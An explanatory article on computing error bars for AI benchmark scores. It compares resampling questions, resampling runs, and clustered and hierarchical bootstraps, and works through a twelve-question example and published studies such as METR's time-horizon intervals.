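# Error bars on benchmark scores: resampling questions, resampling seeds and the wild cluster bootstrap

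## Benchmark scores, repeated runs and the data they produce

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. The score is usually the average mark, so a model that solves 123 of 164 programming problems scores 75%. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and leaderboards rank models by them, often with only a few points between neighbours. An error bar is a range around a score, or around the difference between two scores, that indicates how far chance could have moved it. The standard textbook methods for calculating error bars are for independent observations, but benchmark observations are rarely independent, because questions often come in related groups and a model often answers each question several times. Analysts disagree about how to calculate error bars for such data.

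*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks. It treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a broader phenomenon. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. A benchmark's questions are in effect a sample from a much larger set that its makers could have used. About 81% of the reviewed benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, so answers are normally marked right or wrong. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

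### Why the same model scores differently

A run is one attempt by a model at one question. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 post from the machine-learning conference ICLR, traces differences between runs to sampling, hardware, the environment and the evaluation procedure.

Sampling is the most familiar of these. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The randomness behind one generated answer is called its decoding seed. A different seed may lead to a different first step in a proof, and the proof may then fail.

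The temperature setting controls how often the less likely tokens get picked. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, but in practice answers still vary between runs. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a Qwen model produced 80 different answers when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City.

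The underlying cause is that computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Other users' requests can therefore change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. When the lab switched to routines whose order of addition does not depend on the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

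Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how such rounding affects scores. They ran models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of graphics-processor type, processor count and batch size. With the common 16-bit number format BF16, one small reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of about 9 percentage points across these combinations. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation was zero. On MATH500, the BF16 standard deviation was about 1 point, partly because MATH500 has 500 problems and AIME'24 has 30.

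Repeated runs can diverge more when the model is an agent. An agent is a model inside a program, called a harness or scaffold, that lets it use tools over many steps, so an early difference can grow. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve configurations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between the best and worst of a configuration's ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. Even at temperature zero, Qwen3-32B on one scaffold scored between 19.8% and 25.2%. Attempts at the same task typically diverged within the first few percent of their tokens.

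Those are averages over 500 tasks, and scores on single tasks vary much more between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office workflows in real business software, includes an expense-reimbursement task on which a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times on one machine-learning task. On their quality scale, the median pairing's standard deviation between runs was 0.0107, while the highest and lowest of the six pairings' averages differed by only 0.0095. Comparisons based on three runs per pairing put the weaker pairing ahead 28 to 44% of the time. Because the study used a single task, its data cannot show whether the same pairing would win on another one.

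Some changes in a score come from the test setup rather than run-to-run noise. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the tightest and loosest limits on computing resources, with the same model and tasks. The wording of the prompt can have a larger effect. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, found that Mistral-7B scored 50.1% on a science test under one common prompt style and 72.4% under another. A fixed memory limit or prompt shifts every run in the same direction, so error bars computed from repeated runs don't include its effect.

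### What an error bar claims

The standard error of a score is the standard deviation the score would have across many repeats of the whole experiment. In practice, analysts estimate it from one set of results. For an average of n independent observations, the standard error is the standard deviation of the observations divided by √n. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. A model that solves half of them has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 164), or about 4 percentage points.

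The usual 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or roughly 42% to 58% in the HumanEval example. The 1.96 comes from the normal (bell-shaped) curve. The central limit theorem justifies using this curve because it shows that averages of many independent observations tend towards it.

The "95%" in a 95% confidence interval is its nominal coverage, the share of repeated experiments in which the interval should contain the true value. Actual coverage can differ greatly from this. For example, a model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly will get every question right on a ten-question benchmark about 35% of the time. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero and an interval that contains only 100%, so at least that share of intervals miss the true value. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept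 the usual method for benchmarks with thousands of examples but reject it for small, specialised ones.

Readers also need to know what an error bar represents. In Stats for Evals' *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Ian Arawjo points out that AI companies commonly plot one standard error on each side of the score, which gives only about 68% coverage, and often don't label it. One Anthropic chart had the note "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", but nothing to indicate whether the bars were standard errors or confidence intervals.

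The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally good. Suppose model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. If their answers are unrelated, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points. The observed difference of 2 points is then 0.28 standard errors and the p-value is about 0.78, so equally good models would differ by at least this much about 78% of the time.

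The bootstrap estimates a standard error by resampling the data instead of using a formula. In its ordinary form, the analyst draws observations at random from the data, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original. For HumanEval that means 164 draws from the 164 marks, so some problems appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst computes the new sample's score and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The standard deviation of these scores estimates the standard error, and the range of the middle 95% of them gives a 95% confidence interval.

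The ordinary bootstrap treats each observation as an independent draw. With several runs per question, the analyst has to decide what to resample, and that choice changes what the result means. The job-search company Indeed (2026) tested several strategies on simulated classification data, with 2,000 simulated experiments per setting. Where two of the strategies went wrong, it was because they described a different quantity from the accuracy the analysts wanted to estimate.

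### Paired, clustered, nested and crossed data

An error bar on the difference between two models is meant to give the range of true differences that fit the data. If a 95% interval runs from 2 to 8 points, a true difference of zero fits the data poorly, but an interval from −3 to 13 includes zero, so the better score could easily be luck.

Two models usually answer the same questions, and the comparison should make use of that. A paired difference is model A's score minus model B's on one question, averaged over runs: if A solves a bug in 6 of 9 attempts and B in 3 of 9, the paired difference is one third. Subtracting question by question removes the difficulty that both models share. In symbols,

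Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation, and the covariance Cov is positive when the models tend to succeed on the same questions. They do tend to. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) puts the correlation between frontier models' question scores on popular benchmarks at 0.3 to 0.7. On HumanEval, by Wang's reckoning, pairing cuts the gap that two typical models need for a p-value below 0.05 from 11 points to 8.

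A cluster is a group of observations that may depend on one another but are independent of observations in other groups. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage is likely to answer several of its questions wrongly, so the 9,622 answers carry less information than they would if each question had its own passage. Questions that share a source form a question family.

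Runs of one question also depend on one another, because they share its difficulty. Such data are nested, meaning that each lower-level unit belongs to exactly one higher-level unit. A run belongs to one question, and a DROP question belongs to one passage. The third run on question 1 has no special connection with the third run on question 2, because each had its own decoding seed. In crossed data, every unit of one kind is paired with every unit of another, as when two models both answer all 164 HumanEval problems.

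The right structure depends on how the runs were carried out, not just on how they are labeled. If an evaluator runs the whole benchmark once a day for nine days and the server is slow on the third day, then the third runs of all the questions have the slow server in common. Anthropic has observed anecdotally that pass rates vary with the time of day.

### Variance between questions and within them

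Imagine drawing a question at random and then running a model on it once. Miller writes the resulting score as s = x + ε. Here x is the question mean, the average the model would reach over endless runs on that question, and ε is the random part of this one run, which averages zero. Because ε averages zero on every question, hard or easy, it is uncorrelated with x, and the two variances add:

Var(s) = Var(x) + E[Var(s | question)].

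The law of total variance splits the total variance into the variance of the question means plus the mean variance within questions. Wang calls the first term data variance and the second prediction variance. The same law holds for the paired difference, with A − B in place of s. When a score averages n independently drawn questions with one run each, both terms are divided by n. Extra runs per question reduce only the second term.

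For right-or-wrong scores the second term has a simple form. Let the model solve a question with probability p. A run then earns 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p, around a mean of p, so its variance is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

This variance has a maximum of 0.25 at p = ½, falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9, and is zero at p = 0 and p = 1. A question that a model always solves or always fails therefore adds no run noise, while one it solves half the time adds the most. Because questions differ in difficulty, right-or-wrong benchmark data are almost certain to be heteroscedastic, meaning that the variance of the random error differs between observations. Averaging K runs divides each question's run variance by K but doesn't change the ratios between them.

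The formula also gives an upper limit on the noise from runs. If attempts at 500 tasks are independent, the standard deviation of the overall score between passes is at most √(0.25 / 500), or about 2.2 points. Bjarnason and colleagues measured 1.8 points for Qwen3-32B at temperature zero, not far below this limit.

Two sets of questions with the same average score can differ in where their variance lies. When answers are marked right or wrong, overall accuracy fixes the total variance, which at 83% correct is 0.83 × 0.17, or 0.14. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, compares two sets from BIG-Bench Hard on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently, and more of the variance lay between questions. On a test of logical validity, their answers to the same question varied more, so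 more runs would reduce the error in the average more than on the word problems. For this reason, *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends publishing, alongside accuracy, the variance within questions and the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between clusters (here, questions).

### An example with twelve questions

The examples for every method use the same invented data set, which is small enough to check by hand. It has six families of two questions each, which could be six code repositories with two bugs apiece. Models A and B each attempt every question 9 times, with a new decoding seed each time, and each attempt is either right or wrong.

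| Family | Question | A correct (of 9) | B correct (of 9) | Paired difference | Family average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1a | 9 | 3 | +0.667 | |
| | 1b | 9 | 6 | +0.333 | +0.500 |
| 2 | 2a | 9 | 6 | +0.333 | |
| | 2b | 3 | 0 | +0.333 | +0.333 |
| 3 | 3a | 9 | 9 | 0 | |
| | 3b | 9 | 6 | +0.333 | +0.167 |
| 4 | 4a | 9 | 6 | +0.333 | |
| | 4b | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.167 |
| 5 | 5a | 6 | 9 | −0.333 | |
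| | 5b | 9 | 9 | 0 | −0.167 |
| 6 | 6a | 6 | 0 | +0.667 | |
| | 6b | 3 | 0 | +0.333 | +0.500 |
| All | | 81 of 108 | 54 of 108 | +0.250 | +0.250 |

A scores 75% and B 50%, a difference of 0.25. Averaging over attempts, questions or families gives the same scores, because the families are the same size and every question has the same number of runs. A leads on eight questions, B leads on one (5a), and they tie on three. A leads in five families and B in one.

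A's 108 marks have a total variance of 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The law of total variance splits this into the variance of the twelve question averages, 0.113, and the mean variance within questions, 0.074. A had mixed results on four questions (2b, 5a, 6a and 6b), each with a run variance of ⅓ × ⅔ = 0.222, and uniform results, with zero variance, on the other eight. For B, the two parts are 0.157 and 0.093, with a total of 0.25. The intraclass correlation is thus about 0.6 for both models. The between-question parts are slightly too high as estimates of the true ones, because an average over nine runs still contains a little run noise.

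Run noise varies across questions. On nine questions exactly one of the two models had mixed results, and on the other three (3a, 4b and 5b) neither did. The estimated run variance of those three paired differences is therefore zero, but nine runs are weak evidence that the true variance is zero. A model with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly gets it right in all nine runs about 39% of the time, so the true variance could still be 0.09.

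If the experiment were repeated, the results would depend on what was replaced. With the same twelve questions and new runs, the threes and sixes in the table would shift, the nines and zeros would mostly stay, and the difference would probably land close to 0.25. With two new bugs from each of the same six repositories, every row could change, though family 5 might still favour B. Six new repositories might include no family like the fifth, or three of them. Retraining A and B could change the scores throughout both columns.

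Each kind of repetition would vary the difference by a different amount, so each needs an error bar of a different width around the same 0.25. Which error bar to use depends partly on whether the claim is about benchmark accuracy (the expected score on exactly these questions) or generalized accuracy (the expected score on the wider population they represent). Analysts can agree on every entry in the table and still disagree about which of these numbers would change if the experiment were repeated.

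## The case for resampling questions and averaging their runs

One view is that repeating the experiment should use new questions. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population, so the goal is to estimate generalized accuracy.

The argument for resampling questions is that people use a benchmark to measure a broader ability. They read a HumanEval score to learn how well a model programs, and each of the 164 problems is one piece of evidence about that. Running a problem more times makes its result more precise but doesn't add another piece of evidence. The number of independent questions therefore limits the precision of the score, however many runs there are. If the questions come in families, the number of families sets the limit. Most readers take a leaderboard to mean that model A would also beat model B on new questions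 of the same kind, and an error bar that leaves out the choice of questions is too narrow for that claim.

But benchmark makers seldom draw questions at random. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 problems from the programming site LeetCode. They used the newest problems available, and they call it an idealisation to treat their results as estimates for a larger population of problems. For hand-picked test sets, Indeed suggests reading the interval as a measure of how sensitive the result is to the questions included. This is a weaker claim, but readers can still use the interval to see when a handful of questions decides the ranking.

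### Miller's formulas

Each question enters the formulas once. If a model attempts question i K times, its score sᵢ is the average of the K marks. With n questions and an overall average of s̄, the standard error is

SE = √[ Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1) / n ].

The sum Σ runs over all n questions. Dividing it by n − 1 gives the variance of the question scores, and dividing by n again gives the variance of their average. To compare two models, let dᵢ be the paired difference on question i and d̄ the average of these differences. The formula keeps its shape:

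SE(paired) = √[ Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1) / n ].

In the twelve-question example, the squared deviations of the paired differences from their mean of 0.25 add up to 0.917. Dividing by 11 and then by 12 gives 0.0069, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.083. The mean difference is therefore 3.0 standard errors from zero, with a p-value of about 0.003. Ignoring the pairing and combining the two models' separate standard errors would give 0.157, nearly twice as much, because the models' question scores have a correlation of 0.73.

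Both formulas assume that the questions are independent. For questions in families, Miller borrows the clustered standard error from the social sciences. Write uᵢ for the deviation sᵢ − s̄. Then

SE(clustered) = √[ SE² + (1/n²) Σ uᵢuⱼ ],

where the sum takes every pair of different questions i and j from the same family, in both orders. The product uᵢuⱼ is positive when the model does better than average on both questions or worse than average on both. If questions in a family have nothing to do with one another, the positive and negative products roughly cancel and the formula falls back to the ordinary standard error. If a family's questions always succeed or fail together, each family counts as a single observation. The adjustment can be large: on the reading test DROP it tripled the standard error.

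For the paired difference, uᵢ becomes dᵢ − d̄, and the formula is

SE(paired, clustered) = (1/n) √[ Σ uᵢuⱼ ],

where the sum now also includes each question paired with itself. Within one family these products add up to the square of the family's total deviation, which makes the calculation easy by hand. In the example the six family totals are 0.5, 0.167, −0.167, −0.167, −0.833 and 0.5. Their squares add up to 1.278, the square root of that is 1.130, and dividing by 12 gives 0.094.

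That figure is a little too small because the analyst measures deviations from the data's own average, which always lies closer to the data than the true average does. The usual correction multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of families. Miller's formula leaves this factor out. With six families the factor is 6/5, which raises the standard error to 0.103. The difference is then 2.42 standard errors from zero.

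The p-value depends on the reference curve. The normal curve gives about 0.015. But six families give a poor estimate of the standard error, and the t distribution allows for that with heavier tails. With G − 1 = 5 degrees of freedom, it gives a p-value of 0.060 and a 95% interval from −0.015 to 0.515. The difference is therefore significant at the 5% level under the normal curve but not under the t distribution. The economists Cameron and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* (Douglas Miller, not Evan), warn that standard tests can find too many significant differences when there are only 5 to 30 clusters.

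Evaluation software has adopted much of this. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, averages repeated runs of a question by default before it computes a standard error, according to the institute's *Scoring Metrics*. If the user supplies a cluster label, the default confidence interval uses a t distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of clusters.

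### What averaging runs can achieve

Write Q for the variance of the true question means and R for the mean variance of single runs within questions, the two parts of the law of total variance. With K runs per question, the variance of the overall score is

(Q + R/K) / n.

In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, so Q = 1/12 and R = 1/6. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the variance by a third, four by half and six by five ninths, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

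For multiple-choice tests without written reasoning, the analyst can remove R altogether by using the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer as the score. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce R. In a true-or-false version of the same case, a model at temperature zero always gets a question right if its chance was above one half before the temperature was lowered, and always gets it wrong otherwise. R falls to zero, but Q rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total for a single run is 1/4 either way, but at temperature zero averaging runs can't reduce it.

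The same quantities tell an evaluator how many questions to collect. Suppose the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the 5% significance level. The required number of questions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (Q + R_A/K_A + R_B/K_B) / δ²,

where Q is now the variance of the true paired differences, and each model has its own run variance and number of runs. With Q = 1/9 and no run noise, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions. With only 198 questions and R = 1/6 for both models, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

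### The cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap applies the same idea by resampling. For two models that have each attempted n questions K times, it works as follows:

1. Draw n questions at random from the n in the benchmark, with replacement.
2. For every question drawn, take all K runs of model A and all K runs of model B. A question drawn twice counts twice.
3. Compute A's average score minus B's on this artificial benchmark.
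4. Repeat a few thousand times, and take the standard error and the 95% interval from the spread of the results, as in the ordinary bootstrap.

If the questions come in families, the analyst draws families in the first step and keeps all their questions and runs. In the example, a draw of families 1, 2, 3, 5, 5 and 6 gives a difference of 0.194. Over many draws, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.094, the same as Miller's clustered formula gives without the G/(G − 1) correction.

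Each draw of questions should be the same for both models. With separate draws, A's artificial benchmark would sometimes contain more easy questions than B's, and the interval would reflect differences in difficulty that cannot arise when both models answer the same questions.

Field and Welsh (2007) show in *Bootstrapping clustered data* that the cluster bootstrap's variance estimates are consistent under both models of clustered data they study, meaning that the estimates approach the true value as the data grow. Resampling residuals gives consistent estimates under only one of the models.

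Recent evaluations use the method at several levels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) averages a model's five runs on each question, then applies an ordinary bootstrap to the questions. For an average score with equal numbers of runs, this is equivalent to resampling questions with all their runs. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) has many variants of 29 base tasks. It resamples the base tasks 20,000 times, keeping all the variants of each task together. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, has 1,200 pairs of proposals from 200 groups, each with a shared research context. Resampling groups instead of pairs widened the intervals by 11 to 27% but did not change the most common ranking of the models.

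Indeed applied the paired version to mathematics and biology questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. It compared two ways of prompting the same model, asking it to reason step by step or to answer directly, with five runs of each. On 1,351 mathematics questions, step-by-step prompting lowered Qwen 3 8B's score by 1.0 point (95% interval −1.6 to −0.4). On 717 biology questions, it raised the score by 0.6 points, but the interval included zero (−0.1 to 1.3).

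### Why the runs need no second draw

The cluster bootstrap never resamples runs, but it still accounts for run noise because that noise is already in the question averages. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of several questions correctly. After nine runs, some of its averages will be 3/9 and others 6/9, even though every true mean is one half. In general, if the true means have variance Q and runs of the same question have average variance R, the averages over K runs have variance Q + R/K. Resampling questions reproduces all of that variance. This works even with one run per question, although one run per question isn't enough to estimate how much of the variance comes from runs.

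In the example, the paired differences have a variance of 0.083 across questions. The estimated run variance R, for one run of A minus one run of B, is 0.1875, and dividing by nine runs gives 0.021. So run noise makes up about a quarter of the variance that the question bootstrap measures.

A two-stage bootstrap, also called a hierarchical bootstrap, adds a step. After drawing a question, the analyst draws K runs with replacement from that question's K runs. The variance this adds is easy to derive. K observed runs vary around their own average with an expected variance of (K − 1)R/K, slightly less than R. The average of K fresh draws from them has a variance K times smaller, (K − 1)R/K². Spread over n questions, the total becomes

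[ Q + R/K + (K − 1)R/K² ] / n = [ Q + (2 − 1/K) R/K ] / n.

(This leaves out the factor (n − 1)/n by which any bootstrap over questions underestimates the variance. The effect is negligible for large n.) The correct variance contains R/K once, but the two-stage bootstrap includes it 1.5 times with two runs, 1.8 times with five and 1.89 times with nine. In the example, resampling only the questions gives a standard error of 0.080, and the two-stage bootstrap gives 0.089.

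Pons (2007), in *Bootstrap of means under stratified sampling*, derived a similar result for clusters in general. In that version, the second step draws one observation fewer than the cluster contains, so the within-cluster variance is counted exactly twice. Pons calls the resulting variance "unsuitable".

Some analysts still use the second draw. Zhou and colleagues give the same formula for the excess but keep the two-stage bootstrap, because resampling only the questions makes the intervals slightly too narrow with 99 problems. In their simulations, the two-stage intervals covered the true value 94.9 to 95.6% of the time, and the questions-only intervals covered it 93.5 to 94.8% of the time. The second draw widened the intervals by only 0.3 to 4.8%, since most of the variance lay between problems. Pooling all 495 runs as if they were independent reduced coverage to between 60 and 72%.

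Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated texts nested within the people who wrote them. The hierarchical bootstrap was more accurate than the cluster bootstrap when each person wrote a moderate number of texts, but too conservative when each wrote only a few. In the formula, the double-counted part shrinks as the number of observations per cluster grows, so with more texts it may be just large enough to offset the cluster bootstrap's overly narrow intervals in small samples. If so, two errors are cancelling, and an analyst can't count on them to cancel in another data set. A correction for the number of clusters, such as G/(G − 1) with a t distribution, widens the intervals directly.

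### Indeed's simulation of five bootstraps

Indeed tested what happens when run noise dominates. It simulated a model that assigns one of four labels to each input and is right 70% of the time. Each of the 2,000 trials per setting used 5,000 bootstrap samples. The results for 200 questions were:

| Method | Runs per question | Coverage of 95% interval | Average width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bootstrap | 1 | 96.0% | 12.7 |
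| Cluster: draw questions, keep all runs | 5 | 95.2% | 5.9 |
| Hierarchical: draw questions, then runs | 5 | 98.9% | 7.8 |
| Single-draw: draw questions, keep one random run of each | 5 | 100.0% | 12.7 |
| Majority vote: reduce runs to the most common label, then draw questions | 5 | 0.0% | 8.9 |

The hierarchical result matches the double-counting formula almost exactly. Only about 2.5% of the total variance in this simulation lies between questions, so Q = 0.025 and R = 0.975. With K = 5, the formula predicts intervals 31% wider than they should be, which would cover the true value about 99% of the time. The simulated intervals were also 31% wider than those of the cluster bootstrap.

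The single-draw bootstrap makes the interval too wide because its artificial benchmarks are less precise than the real one. The reported score averages five runs per question, but each bootstrap score uses only one. The interval is therefore as wide as it would be if the evaluator had run each question once.

Majority voting fails for a different reason. It estimates the accuracy of the vote instead of the accuracy of a single run. If a model is right 70% of the time on every question and there are two possible labels, the majority of three runs is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78%. The interval then settles around 78% when the target is 70%. With three runs, coverage had already fallen to 6.7%, and adding questions lowers it further because the interval narrows around the wrong number. With two runs, coverage was 95.3%, since breaking ties at random gives the same accuracy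 as a single run. If a product takes a vote among several runs, the voted accuracy is the right target.

The simulation has an unusually small share of variance between questions, and Indeed points out that this exaggerates the gaps between methods. As that share grows, the hierarchical and single-draw intervals approach the cluster bootstrap's. The simulation also draws every question independently, so it cannot test how the methods perform when questions come in families.

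### Formula or bootstrap

Miller and Indeed agree on the unit of evidence but disagree about the bootstrap. Miller considers it "unnecessary unless a complicated sampling scheme or estimator is being used", and Indeed accepts this for plain accuracy. With 200 questions and five runs, intervals from the normal approximation covered the true value 94.7% of the time and those from the cluster bootstrap 95.2%. The difference is within simulation noise, and the intervals were practically the same width.

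Indeed replies that the exceptions are common. Average cost and response time have skewed distributions, some model outputs are not numbers, and many measures have no convenient formula. One such measure is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Indeed knows of a standard-error formula for kappa with one run per question, but no clean extension to several runs. The cluster bootstrap needed no new derivation for kappa and had 94.3% coverage at the same settings. An analyst therefore loses nothing by using Miller's formula for a difference in average scores, but the bootstrap is worth the trouble when the result is more complicated than an average.

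### METR's time-horizon intervals

METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI models can do autonomously, publishes such a result. Its 50% time horizon is the task length at which a model should succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. METR estimates it by fitting an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against task length. METR (2026) describes a set of about 230 tasks from about 80 families of 1 to 20 tasks each, with typically eight attempts at each task. Tasks in large families get less weight.

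*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure and computed its intervals with 10,000 samples from a three-level bootstrap. For each sample, the bootstrap draws task families with replacement, then tasks within each family, then attempts within each task. METR still uses this design, and recomputes the weights and refits the curve for every sample.

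These intervals should be somewhat too wide, because most of the variation between tasks in a family, and between attempts at a task, is counted twice, while the variation between families is correctly counted once. *Rank Intraclass Correlation for Clustered Data* (2023), which studies a measure of correlation rather than an average, recommends drawing only the top-level units when clustered data have three levels, partly because drawing within clusters introduces bias. In the twelve-question example, drawing families, questions and runs gives a standard error of 0.111, compared with 0.094 for drawing families alone. Some of that excess offsets the underestimate that comes from having only six families, but with 80 families the underestimate is under 1%.

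Resampling attempts probably adds little to the width of METR's intervals. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Resampling attempts changes nothing on a task where every attempt had the same result. Resampling tasks within families may matter more, though not for families with a single task. Because the horizon comes from a fitted curve, the formula for averages gives only the direction of the error. METR publishes its data and code, so anyone could measure the size of the error by rerunning the bootstrap and resampling only families.

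Correcting for the excess would probably not change METR's error bars much. METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. If the excess were as large as in the twelve-question example, the correction would shrink a factor of 2 to about 1.8.

Comparisons between models are a bigger concern, because METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model and its published intervals don't show how much error two models share. Kwa and colleagues note that models share much of their error, since an unusually easy or hard set of tasks moves every model's horizon in the same direction, so they trust the trend across models more than any single model's horizon. Two models' intervals can therefore overlap widely even when one model is reliably better. A test of the difference would need to use the same resampled task families for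 both models.

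## The case for treating the questions as fixed and resampling only runs

Resampling questions makes sense only if other questions could have been used instead, which is not true of some tests. A software company may keep a regression suite, a list of tasks that its product handled in the last version and must still handle in the next. A customer may require a model to pass a particular safety checklist, or a laboratory may want to know how many problems on a published list of open conjectures its model can solve. A bootstrap that draws one of these items twice and leaves another out simulates a test that nobody will give. Since only the runs could have come out differently on these tests, the error bar should include only run noise.

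Wang accepts treating the questions as fixed in a few cases, such as a driving theory test whose questions are public, or an important open problem, where nobody would object to a sample size of one. For most benchmarks, Wang, like Miller, wants the error bar to account for the choice of questions.

The prompts in a safety test can be treated as fixed or as a sample. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) describes a safety evaluation as a check on whether the model did the right thing with a specific input. A list of such checks can be a requirement in itself, in which case the prompts are fixed. But developers also use the results to decide whether a model is ready for release. For that decision the prompts are a sample, because users will type prompts that are not on the list.

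### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

The terms benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy come from *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3). Benchmark accuracy is the average of a model's expected scores over the n questions in the benchmark, while generalized accuracy is the average over all potential questions similar to those. Evaluators usually estimate both with the average observed score, so the choice between them mainly affects the error bar.

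Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the intervals were wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In those pairs, one model is better on the benchmark's questions, but the data don't establish that it would be better on others.

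NIST also warns of an error in the cautious direction. The usual standard error includes the differences between questions, so it gives needlessly wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. (For generalized accuracy, the same work favours mixed models.)

### The runs-only standard error

With new questions, the variance of a score is (Q + R/K)/n, where Q is the variance between questions and R the average run variance within them. If the questions are fixed, Q drops out. To estimate R, the analyst takes the K marks on question i, adds up their squared distances from their own average, and divides by K − 1. Call the result vᵢ. Then

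SE(runs) = √[ v̄ / (K n) ],

where v̄ is the average of vᵢ over the n questions. For right-or-wrong marks with average āᵢ, the calculation reduces to vᵢ = āᵢ(1 − āᵢ) × K/(K − 1).

The variance of the difference between two models' scores is the sum of their variances. Pairing the scores by question doesn't change this, because the models' decoding seeds are independent and their run noise therefore has zero covariance. A reader can combine two published runs-only standard errors as √(SE_A² + SE_B²), but this would be wrong for error bars that include the choice of questions.

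In the twelve-question example, every mixed result is a 3 or a 6 out of 9, so its vᵢ is 2/9 × 9/8, or 0.25. Model A has four mixed results and B has five, so the run variance averaged over the twelve questions is 0.083 for A and 0.104 for B. These add up to 0.1875. Dividing by 9 runs and 12 questions gives 0.00174, and the square root of that, 0.042, is the standard error of the difference between the models. The difference of 0.25 is 6.0 standard errors from zero, with a 95% interval from 0.168 to 0.332.

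Resampling questions gave a standard error of 0.083, and the family-level formula with its small-sample correction gave 0.103 and an interval that included zero. So A is almost certainly better than B on these twelve bugs, but the evidence that it would be better on six new repositories falls short of the 5% level. NIST found the same pattern on GPQA-Diamond.

### Why resampling runs gives too little variance

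The bootstrap version keeps every question and draws K runs with replacement from each question's own K runs. Without a correction it understates the run variance, because the artificial runs scatter around the observed average instead of the true one. As in the second step of the two-stage bootstrap, the run variance it reproduces is on average only

R − R/K = R × (K − 1)/K.

If a model solves a question half the time and is run on it twice, the two runs have a 50% chance of agreeing, which gives a variance of zero, and a 50% chance of differing, which gives a variance of 0.25. The average variance is 0.125, half the true value. With five runs the bootstrap standard error is about 11% too small, and with nine about 6%. In the example it is 0.039 instead of 0.042.

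With one run per question, the bootstrap draws the same run for each question every time, so the error bar has zero width however much the model's answers vary between runs. The usual standard error then serves as a conservative substitute, because it estimates (Q + R)/n and so tends to overestimate R/n.

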